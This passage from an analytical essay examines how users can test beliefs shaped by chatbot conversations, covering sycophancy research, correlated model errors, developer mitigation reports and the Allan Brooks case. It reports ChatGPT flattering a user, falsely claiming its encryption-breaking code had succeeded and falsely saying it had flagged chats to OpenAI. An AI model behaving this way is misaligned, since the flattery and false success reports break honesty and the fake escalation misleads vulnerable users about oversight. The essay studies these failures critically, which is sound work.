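Priya's belief fails the condition even if it is true. If her manager had invited only budget holders, she would still have suspected him, because she never looked at the list. If she had looked and found all her peers on it, her belief would at least be sensitive to that one way of being wrong.

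Sensitivity is hard to judge because it concerns a situation that did not happen, but a user can sometimes create something close to it. The man who thinks an old friend is drifting away could show the chatbot messages from another friend whose loyalty he doesn't doubt, and express the same worry about them. If the chatbot finds those messages distant too, its verdict on the first friend probably came from the worry.

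The philosopher Jonathan Vogel objects that sensitivity is too strict. Suppose you see that your friend Omar has new shoes. You seem to know that he has them, and also that you are not mistaken about it. But if you were mistaken, you would still believe that you weren't, so this second belief is not sensitive. A user's belief that her assistant isn't misleading her has the same problem, because she would still hold it if the assistant were misleading her successfully. Sensitivity therefore works better as a test of particular claims, such as who was on the invitation list, than as a test of the source's reliability.

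### A fuel gauge that vouches for itself

Users do form opinions about reliability, but one tempting way of doing so gives them no evidence. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After doing this every day for weeks, she counts an unbroken run of correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The gauge in the example really is reliable, but Roxanne has learned nothing about its reliability, because she would have recorded a perfect score for a broken gauge too.

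The example was a problem for reliabilists. Because the gauge is reliable, they would have to count each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank as justified, along with the conclusion she draws from them. Cohen argues that the same problem arises for every theory on which a source can justify a belief before one has reason to think the source reliable.

Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's investigation could not have gone against her. He calls an investigation "no-lose" when three things hold:

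1. At the start, the person has no justification for the claim.
2. She knows that she will not end up with justification for rejecting it.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

He thinks a correct theory of justification should not allow this, except in a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. In his example, the King of England hears a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The King orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has no true ones. The stories turn out to be true, but it would be absurd for the King to treat them as confirmation of the rumour, because he would have heard such stories either way. A user who asks an assistant to list the signs that her manager feels threatened is in a similar position, unless a short list would have changed her mind.

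Some circularity is unavoidable. Titelbaum mentions James Van Cleve's argument that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and people's reasons for trusting their eyes do come partly from what they have seen. But using a source to check itself can still reveal errors, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Priya could test the assistant this way by describing the same events in two new conversations, once as herself and once as her manager. If it sided with each narrator in turn, she would have evidence that its verdict depended on who was telling the story. If it gave the same verdict twice, she would know only that it was consistent.

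Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum complains that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what makes such a check independent. The most useful answer is that a check is independent when its errors have different causes from the errors of the thing being checked. For example, a loose wire can make the gauge misread but has no effect on the dipstick.

### What a second yes is worth

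The value of independence is easy to calculate. Suppose a user thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true. She asks a source that says yes to 90% of such claims when they are true and 30% when they are false. If the source says yes, her odds should triple from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a 25% chance, because a yes is three times as likely when the claim is true.

| What she hears | How sure she should be |
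|---|---|
| One yes from this source | 25% |
| Another yes, from an independent source of the same quality | 50% |
| Another yes from the same assistant, which is repeating itself | 25% |
| Another yes, from a model that copies the first 60% of the time and otherwise judges for itself | About 31% |
| Only a yes from an assistant that agrees 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true | 10% |

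The copying model outputs "yes" 96% of the time when the claim is true (60% from copying, plus 90% of the remaining 40%) and 72% of the time when it is false (60% from copying, plus 30% of the remaining 40%). A "yes" is therefore only a third more likely when the claim is true, which makes it weak evidence for the claim.

The copying model's disagreement is much stronger evidence than its agreement. It can disagree with the first model only when it has judged for itself, so its disagreement counts for as much as an independent source's. Either would lower her confidence from 25% to about 5%. A second assistant that mostly echoes the first is therefore still worth asking, because it will occasionally disagree.

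Someone who mistakes repetition for new evidence can go badly wrong. If the user counts five yeses from one assistant as five sources, she reaches 96% confidence when she should still be at 25%. Asking again can help, because a model's answers vary by chance and a repeated yes makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. But repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The last row of the table is an extreme case, but perhaps only slightly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites a test of models that interpret medical images, in which users suggested biased answers. Even the best-performing commercial model was sycophantic about 46% of the time, and many specialised medical models were sycophantic more than 95% of the time. These figures do not include how often the models would have agreed with a correct suggestion, which is also needed to judge how much evidence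 their agreement provides.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The largest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% that random guessing would produce. In another set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing.

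Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who compares answers from the two best assistants she can find may therefore see both make the same mistake. The researchers also had models grade one another. Graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

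*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so some model had the correct answer on about nine in ten of the questions that the majority got wrong. Seeing that disagreement, which a majority vote hides, would have given a user a reason to look up the law, but it would not have shown which model to believe.

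When every model gives the same answer and the answer key disagrees, the key may be mistaken, so a shared error is not always a shared misconception. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer on one of these problems, and 36 did on six others. People also fall for the same attractive wrong answers, and these studies do not show whether two models resemble each other more than two doctors from the same medical school do.

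The figures also cannot replace the 60% in the worked example, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A user still needs to know how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, about 2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, about 8% of the answers they agree on will be wrong.

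On private matters, the user may be a bigger source of shared error among assistants than their training data. Priya could consult assistants from five companies, but they would all learn about the meetings from her.

### Predicting one's own change of mind

The checks so far require a source outside the conversation. Another test needs only a record of what the user believed and when. If Priya expects tonight's conversation to leave her more suspicious of her manager, she should be more suspicious already, or else admit that the conversation will move her for some reason other than evidence. A rational person often expects to change her mind, but she can't predict the direction from what she believes now. In probability theory, a quantity with this property is called a martingale:

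expected future belief = current belief

The user in the worked example satisfies this. At 10%, she expects a yes 36% of the time, which would raise her probability to 25%, and a no 64% of the time, which would lower it to about 1.6%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each answer, is exactly 10%.

That average depends on her own view of the source. Suppose the source is the assistant that says yes 90% of the time, regardless of whether the claim is true. She still expects her confidence to average 10%, so she is perfectly rational given what she believes about the source. An observer who knows the assistant can predict that her confidence will rise to about 23% on average. She could discover this only by counting the answers. Over 20 such claims, she would expect about seven yeses but hear about 18.

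A user can pass even the observer's version of the test without learning anything. Batista and Griffiths describe a chatbot that picks examples as though the user's guess were true, and they call her resulting update circular. Averaged over many such users, belief in a given guess stays where it started, yet each user becomes more confident in her own guess without receiving any evidence for it. Passing the test therefore rules out a predictable pull in one direction, but it doesn't show that the user's beliefs track the truth.

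He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the idea into a measurement and applied it to language models. They asked six models to reason about three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it expressed belief in the answer at each stage, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line:

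change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The Martingale Score, M, should be about zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise further than beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

When models reasoned step by step on their own, the entrenchment score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on contested opinions. At 0.103, if a model starts out 30 points surer of one claim than of another, the gap grows by about three points with each step of reasoning. Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. When two copies of a model debated each other, there was no significant entrenchment on forecasts, but there was in 11 of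 18 combinations on papers.

Higher scores went with worse forecasts, which is the main reason to think the measure picks up a fault in reasoning. The link is a correlation across setups, although he and his colleagues describe it as causal, and they did not find it for papers. A positive score could also occur without such a fault, if a model opens with a cautious sentence and states its full confidence only at the end.

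None of this measures what happens to users, though He and colleagues suggest extending the method to sycophancy and to people working with AI. Researchers could ask many people to record their confidence in a claim before and after talking to an assistant, then test whether their initial confidence predicts the change. One person's history proves little, since Priya might have gone from 30% to 90% because she found good evidence.

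### What happens to an outsider's objection

Nguyen (2020), in *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, agrees with Hardwig that people cannot avoid depending on one another, and argues that echo chambers exploit this. In what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from outsiders. Someone who gets her news from friends may never come across a relevant fact, but nothing stops her from accepting it if she does. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but distrust them, because the group's core beliefs give them reasons to. Contact with outsiders can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, since members have learned to expect the criticism.

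Nguyen's definition is about communities, and his main example draws on research into the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. *An Echo Chamber of One* applies the idea to a single user and an assistant, which adapts to her with each turn, unlike a social media feed. Most conversations with assistants are bubbles at worst. Priya's conversation lacked the view of a budget holder, which she could have got by asking a colleague. The man with the distant friend is closer to an echo chamber, because he and the chatbot have already agreed on what a friendly message would mean.

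Distrusting outsiders is sometimes correct. A tobacco company's denial that smoking is dangerous should not reassure anyone. The distrust is reasonable because there is evidence of the company's motive apart from its disagreement.

A rule of probability also helps separate the cases. An event supports a belief only if the event is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false, and in that case the event's absence counts against the belief. If a warm message from the friend suggests guilt, and therefore that the friend is drifting away, a cold message should reassure the man. He takes both as confirmation that the friend is drifting away, which no consistent set of probabilities allows.

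Agreement from outsiders can also mislead. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads a second copy of the same newspaper to confirm the first. In a subtler case, a man who believes in the Paleo diet chooses whom to trust partly by whether they believe in it too, and is then impressed that they all agree. Each of them may have thought about it independently, but they agree because of how he chose them. Users who compare notes in a forum for people with "awakened" chatbots have a similar problem. Nguyen accepts, following David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, that agreement can carry weight without independence. Most scientists have not analysed the climate data themselves, but their agreement still carries weight because they have good grounds for choosing which specialists to trust.

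### Allan Brooks and Lawrence

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times report by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, reconstructs the episode from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages.

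Brooks began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi. He remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too flat, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He and ChatGPT developed a theory in which numbers emerge over time. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, and the theory came to be called Chronoarithmics. The belief they built together was coherent enough to absorb new developments. If the theory broke encryption, the world was in danger and Brooks had to warn the authorities, and if they did not answer, he could take their silence as a sign that the matter was serious.

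Brooks had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. The list was not evidence for his theory, because ChatGPT could have produced it for anyone.

By the reasoning in the worked example, 50 reassurances from one assistant are no more evidence than one if it is repeating itself, and no evidence at all if it would have reassured Brooks whether or not his claim was true. The claim was also far less than 10% likely to begin with. If someone who had not finished high school had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking modern encryption in this way, it would take 13 independent yeses of the quality in the example to raise that chance above half. Chandra and colleagues note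 that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but carried on.

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote programs to attack real encryption, and when they made little progress, it falsely reported success. Brooks could not read the programs well enough to tell. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the Times, said it blurred precise technical terms with informal meanings. But a layperson can test a claim to have broken encryption. Someone else could have sent Brooks an encrypted message for him to try to read. The only expert who answered his emails, a mathematician at an American federal agency, asked him for proof that the method worked.

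ChatGPT also invented outside checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the conversations and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged them to the company (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, Fortune's Chinese edition). A user who believes that a person at OpenAI has his messages may take that person's silence for approval.

ChatGPT told Brooks that the experts were silent because his discovery was so serious, and suggested that a security agency was probably watching him. Explanations like these turn a bubble into an echo chamber. Most strangers who email a security agency about a revolutionary theory get no reply whether or not they are right, so the silence was very weak evidence in either direction. Brooks's best friend Louis couldn't provide an independent check, because he had heard about the theory from Brooks and was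 excited by it too.

Brooks was still partly open to outside evidence, however. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he became less certain when nobody responded, so he did not fully accept ChatGPT's explanation for the silence. He then described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini rated the chances that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He could have explained this away, as ChatGPT had encouraged him to do with the silence, but he believed it.

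Gemini's answer was valuable because it did not depend on three weeks of earlier messages. The Times tested this by giving excerpts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and asking each for the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Each test used fewer than 20 messages, and Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini. Still, the results suggest that a second assistant's independence depends heavily on what the user pastes into it.

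Gemini might also have dismissed a genuine discovery by an amateur. If so, its rejection was weak evidence about the mathematics, and the main reason to doubt the claim was that it was extremely improbable to begin with. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that none of it was real. That admission deserves no more weight than the earlier reassurances, because Brooks had changed his mind by then and ChatGPT may have been agreeing with him again.

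### Facts, values and life stories

Brooks's belief was unusually easy to test because it concerned a public fact. The same criteria help less with a moral judgement or an account of one's own life.

| Criterion | Factual claims | Value claims | Self-narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Exposes contradictions but cannot choose between consistent stories | Exposes double standards but cannot settle a clash between consistent outlooks | Shows that a story hangs together, even if it is about the wrong person |
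| Sensitivity | Works if a false claim would leave some trace | Works for the facts behind a judgement | Works for events, but not where believing the story makes it true |
| Independence | Usually the strongest test | Shows who else agrees, and whether they agree for the same reasons | Relatives and old records can correct events, but motives much less |
| Martingale test | Reveals a predictable pull, given many beliefs | Works without an answer key, but shows drift and not error | Needs a note of what the person believed beforehand |
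| Treatment of objections | Shows whether any evidence could count against the claim | Shows whether a critic could ever have a point | Shows whether anyone else may correct the story, though they may be wrong |

A shared frame about values is hard to check partly because nobody can verify the experts. Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if there is no empirical way to check whether a supposed expert is one, and suggests that morality and art may be examples. If morality is one, a user can't establish an assistant's track record on moral questions, or a second adviser's.

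Someone deciding whether to support a building project can test the facts on which her judgement rests. She can find out whether the forest on the site is only scrubland, even if the facts can't settle how many jobs its wildlife is worth. She can also test whether the judgement is hers. If one conversation persuades her to support the project and a new one, in which she asks for the opposite case, persuades her to oppose it, her opinion is following the assistant. A stable opinion would not prove her right, but it would be better evidence of what she values. These tests are worth doing because He et al. found that models became more entrenched on contested opinions than on forecasts.

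Only some parts of a self-narrative can be shown to be false. Schechtman requires the story to fit basic facts, such as which meetings Priya missed, and a colleague or an old calendar could show that she has those wrong. No check can show that her choice of emphasis is false, though the calendar may show what she left out.

The hardest case is a story that comes true because the person acts on it. Suppose Priya tells an assistant that her colleagues are leaving her out, then goes quiet in meetings, and they stop inviting her. An honest colleague with no connection to the assistant would now confirm that she is being left out, but this is partly the result of her own withdrawal. To find out whether the story was true when she first told it, she would have to look at the invitations from before that conversation.

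## What keeps a shared frame open to correction?

Developers can train assistants to agree less readily, and users can word their questions more neutrally. Both measures make assistants less sycophantic in tests. It is mostly unknown whether they also make users' beliefs easier to correct, because nearly all the tests score the assistant's replies and very few measure what users believed afterwards.

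### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) claims that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI measured both rates itself, using prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The company had trained the model not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead it to do so.

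Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

Anthropic therefore wrote artificial relationship problems that included the kinds of pushback that had made Claude give in. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them. Anthropic tested the new models by giving them parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On this test, Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what look like its own earlier messages.

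However, Claude models did most of the grading, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a press report on the company's own tests of the model, suggests a smaller change. Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier models on Anthropic's general behaviour audit, and expert testers still found "sycophantic agreement under pushback".

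Google has published less. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, write that Google has trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective ...". They give no figures and describe no test. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Mental Health Tools to Gemini Chatbot After Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Google did not explain how it had done this. Google lists the training among its measures for acute mental health situations, so it may not cover everyday suspicions.

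It is useful to distinguish a feeling from a claim about its cause. If Priya says she feels pushed aside, an assistant can accept the feeling without accepting that her manager is pushing her aside. But as Myra Cheng says in the report that Hindustan Times carried, a model "has no idea which parts of a prompt are wrong".

Some evidence also comes from outside the large companies. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, using the context faithfully, staying consistent, not agreeing too much and getting facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models, and by up to 17 points on a test with a kind of pressure not used in training.

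They used several rewards because an assistant that never changed its answer would resist pressure perfectly but also ignore good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this fault. If Priya's assistant defends her manager and she then shows it an email in which he admits to excluding her, the assistant should change its answer.

### Settings that could work either way

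Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, consider a wider range of adjustable features, which they call dials. They propose that dials affect beliefs mainly by changing how reliable the assistant seems. The same dial can have opposite effects, depending on how a developer sets it.

| Feature | How it might strengthen a belief | How it might keep a belief open |
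|---|---|---|
| Memory | The assistant brings back old themes, which come to seem more plausible | With less memory, a storyline has less chance to build up |
| Personality | Warmth and agreement make the assistant seem dependable | Well-judged challenge and open uncertainty slow the growth of conviction |
| Speed | Fast replies encourage long sessions | Slower replies give the user time to look elsewhere |
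| Length of replies | Long replies allow elaborate arguments and seem more reliable | Short replies persuade less and give the user more turns to steer |
| Randomness in wording | Predictable replies keep a conversation on its course, while surprising ones can feel like revelations | Moderate variety can suggest other explanations |

Morrin and colleagues hypothesize that an assistant's personality and memory matter more than technical settings such as randomness, but they say nobody yet knows which features have the most influence. They also predict that rewarding assistants during training for challenging users with good judgment would make users more willing to revise their beliefs without making them much less satisfied.

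It is unclear whether limiting an assistant's memory keeps a shared frame open to correction. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues cannot show whether forgetting helped, because no group used a chatbot with memory. Remembering can also help an assistant correct someone. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked whether their texts were clingy and then disputed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It could make the second point only because it had the earlier messages.

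A developer could let an assistant remember facts, such as Priya's allergy to penicillin, but not interpretations, such as "quiet sidelining". No one seems to have tested this.

Stating uncertainty can also backfire. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the detail and confidence of an assistant's answers. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved people furthest towards the assistant's position. When Priya's assistant said that her manager "may" have felt threatened, the caution could have made the idea more persuasive. But Morrin and colleagues cite another study in which moderate expressions of uncertainty produced the most appropriate trust and the best performance. Stated doubt probably helps if it matches the assistant's real chance of being wrong. Otherwise, it may only make the assistant sound judicious.

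An assistant could also ask for the user's reasons before giving its own view. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani and colleagues cite research in which people went along with systems that confidently told them the answer because the systems sounded knowledgeable. The conspiracy dialogues began with people's reasons, but this does not show that asking for them helped. One experiment in *Just the Facts* compares a full conversation with a single message, but both respond to reasons participants had already given. Testing the effect of asking would require a version in which participants were never asked for their reasons.

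### What users can do

Knowing about sycophancy does not always protect users from it, since even the warned users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations sometimes spiralled into false beliefs. The best-tested precaution is to ask the assistant a question instead of stating an opinion.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) turned each of 40 debatable questions, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", into ten statements, some of which began "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of these models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

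Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on it. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the replies were. Rewording a statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewording and passed on only the question.

Part of this gap may come from the grading, because a reply can hardly be marked as too agreeable when the user has expressed no opinion. The questions also had no correct answers, each exchange lasted one turn, and no human users took part. The study therefore shows how to get a less flattering reply, but not whether that reply is more accurate or how it affects the reader. Even so, the advice is easy to follow. Priya could ask why managers leave people out of meetings without saying what she suspects.

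Asking an assistant "Are you sure?" is much less useful. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which this question made models abandon correct answers. When an assistant backs down, the user doesn't know whether it has found a mistake or given in.

Some indirect evidence supports asking an assistant for the strongest opposing case. In *SWAY* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and could backfire, while having them consider the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero. *SyPS* (2026), which tests how wording affects sycophancy, includes prompts in which the user adds that some people think they are wrong. Both papers concern models' replies, and there seems to be no experiment testing whether people's beliefs become more accurate after they ask an assistant for the opposing case.

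In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, random examples helped people more than contradicting ones, so asking for opposing views may not be the best approach. Priya might learn more by asking for all the common explanations than by asking for the opposite of hers.

Whether forming a view before asking helps is untested in this setting. Conlon and Schwardmann had all their participants state a leaning first, so their results cannot show whether this helped. The main argument for it is that if Priya writes down her view with the date and keeps the note to herself, she can later see how far the conversation moved her.

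Allan Brooks's experience with Gemini supports starting a fresh conversation, and so does Anthropic's observation that an already sycophantic conversation is hard to turn around. But no trial seems to have assigned some users to start afresh and others to continue.

There also seems to be no trial that sent users of assistants to consult a person or a record. Doing so could help because a colleague or a calendar will usually be wrong for different reasons than the assistant. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people who asked for guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends, professionals and digital sources. Others said they were using Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, so advice to consult other sources may be right but of little use to them.

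Morrin and colleagues advise clinicians to encourage outside verification, social contact and less overnight use. They call this advice pragmatic because there is so little data.

### What correction costs

An assistant that challenges users more often will sometimes challenge those who are right. Priya's manager may really be sidelining her, and an assistant that keeps suggesting innocent explanations could persuade her to put up with it. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort, and an assistant that questions their memories of the funeral would be tiresome or cruel.

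There is some evidence that reducing sycophancy has drawbacks. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had slightly increased. Dubois and colleagues warn that strong measures against sycophancy could make an assistant seem less empathetic, or evasive when people need clear guidance. Automatically rewording a user's message could also change its meaning.

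Companies may lose customers too. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing its older models, including GPT-4o. Just over 24 hours later, the company said it would bring GPT-4o back, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. It then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

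*Adam Newgas's Shortform* compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that cut off its addicted customers, then gave in when they protested. In Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, Osler also cites the backlash against OpenAI as a sign that people would resist less sycophantic chatbots. Osler argues that companies that profit from engagement have a reason not to build them.

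The reaction is weaker evidence than this suggests. Users also complained that GPT-5 was cold and its answers short, and they had lost a familiar product almost overnight. Surge AI, a data company, found that its evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, but the models differed in tone and in how they handled emotional topics, as well as in flattery. Complaints don't show how many people would have switched to a competitor, and OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4o anyway.

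It is unclear whether a company can make an assistant warmer without making it more likely to agree with users. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that GPT-5 would say things like "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI may have avoided this, but the only evidence is from its own tests.

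### Who should decide when to contradict a user?

An assistant needs some threshold for telling a user that she is wrong. In a simple model, let p be the chance that she is wrong, L the harm of leaving her error alone, and C the harm of contradicting her when she is right. Contradicting her is worthwhile when:

p > C / (C + L)

If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, leaving an error alone might be nine times as bad as a needless correction, so the assistant should speak up when there is more than a 10% chance that she is wrong. If a widower says that his wife would have loved the flowers, a needless correction may be nine times as bad as leaving an error alone, so the assistant should correct him only if there is more than a 90% chance that he is wrong.

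The best argument for letting developers set the threshold is that users are badly placed to set it themselves. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people thought affirming chatbots were unbiased, so those who most needed a challenge might never choose one. Brooks did ask ChatGPT for reality checks, but a setting labelled "challenge me" would not have helped him unless the company had made it work.

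But a developer that sets the threshold for everyone also decides which claims count as errors. OpenAI told Axios that, by its own measurement, GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than earlier models (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). Axios notes that politicians of both American parties want proof that models are unbiased. A government may not be a neutral judge either. A July 2025 US executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of government use, but Axios reports that it was unclear how companies could comply.

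Morrin and colleagues point out that companies can change most of these settings centrally and quickly. They cite antisemitic material produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which reports linked to its maker's campaign against "political correctness". A user who lets a company decide when its assistant corrects her is also trusting the company's future managers, who could change those settings.

OpenAI has moved towards letting users choose ChatGPT's manner while the company sets a minimum for honesty. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, it promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, and it launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI says all four meet its internal standard on sycophancy.

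This seems reasonable for public facts, such as whether a method breaks encryption, if outsiders can check the minimum. On questions of value, the user has a stronger claim to decide how much argument she wants. On private facts, such as what Priya's manager intended, neither she nor the developer knows the answer, but the assistant can say that it has heard only her side, which doesn't contradict anything she has said.

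Outsiders could also study what happens when the threshold moves. Morrin and colleagues suggest recording the date of each major change to an assistant's settings, then looking for shifts in how people use it and in signs of what they believe. They also describe a technique that gradually adjusts the strength of a trait inside a model. Kirk and colleagues have already used it in a long randomised trial of how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its users. A similar trial could vary how readily an assistant disagrees, and measure how often people give up false beliefs, how often they give up true ones, and how many stop using the assistant.
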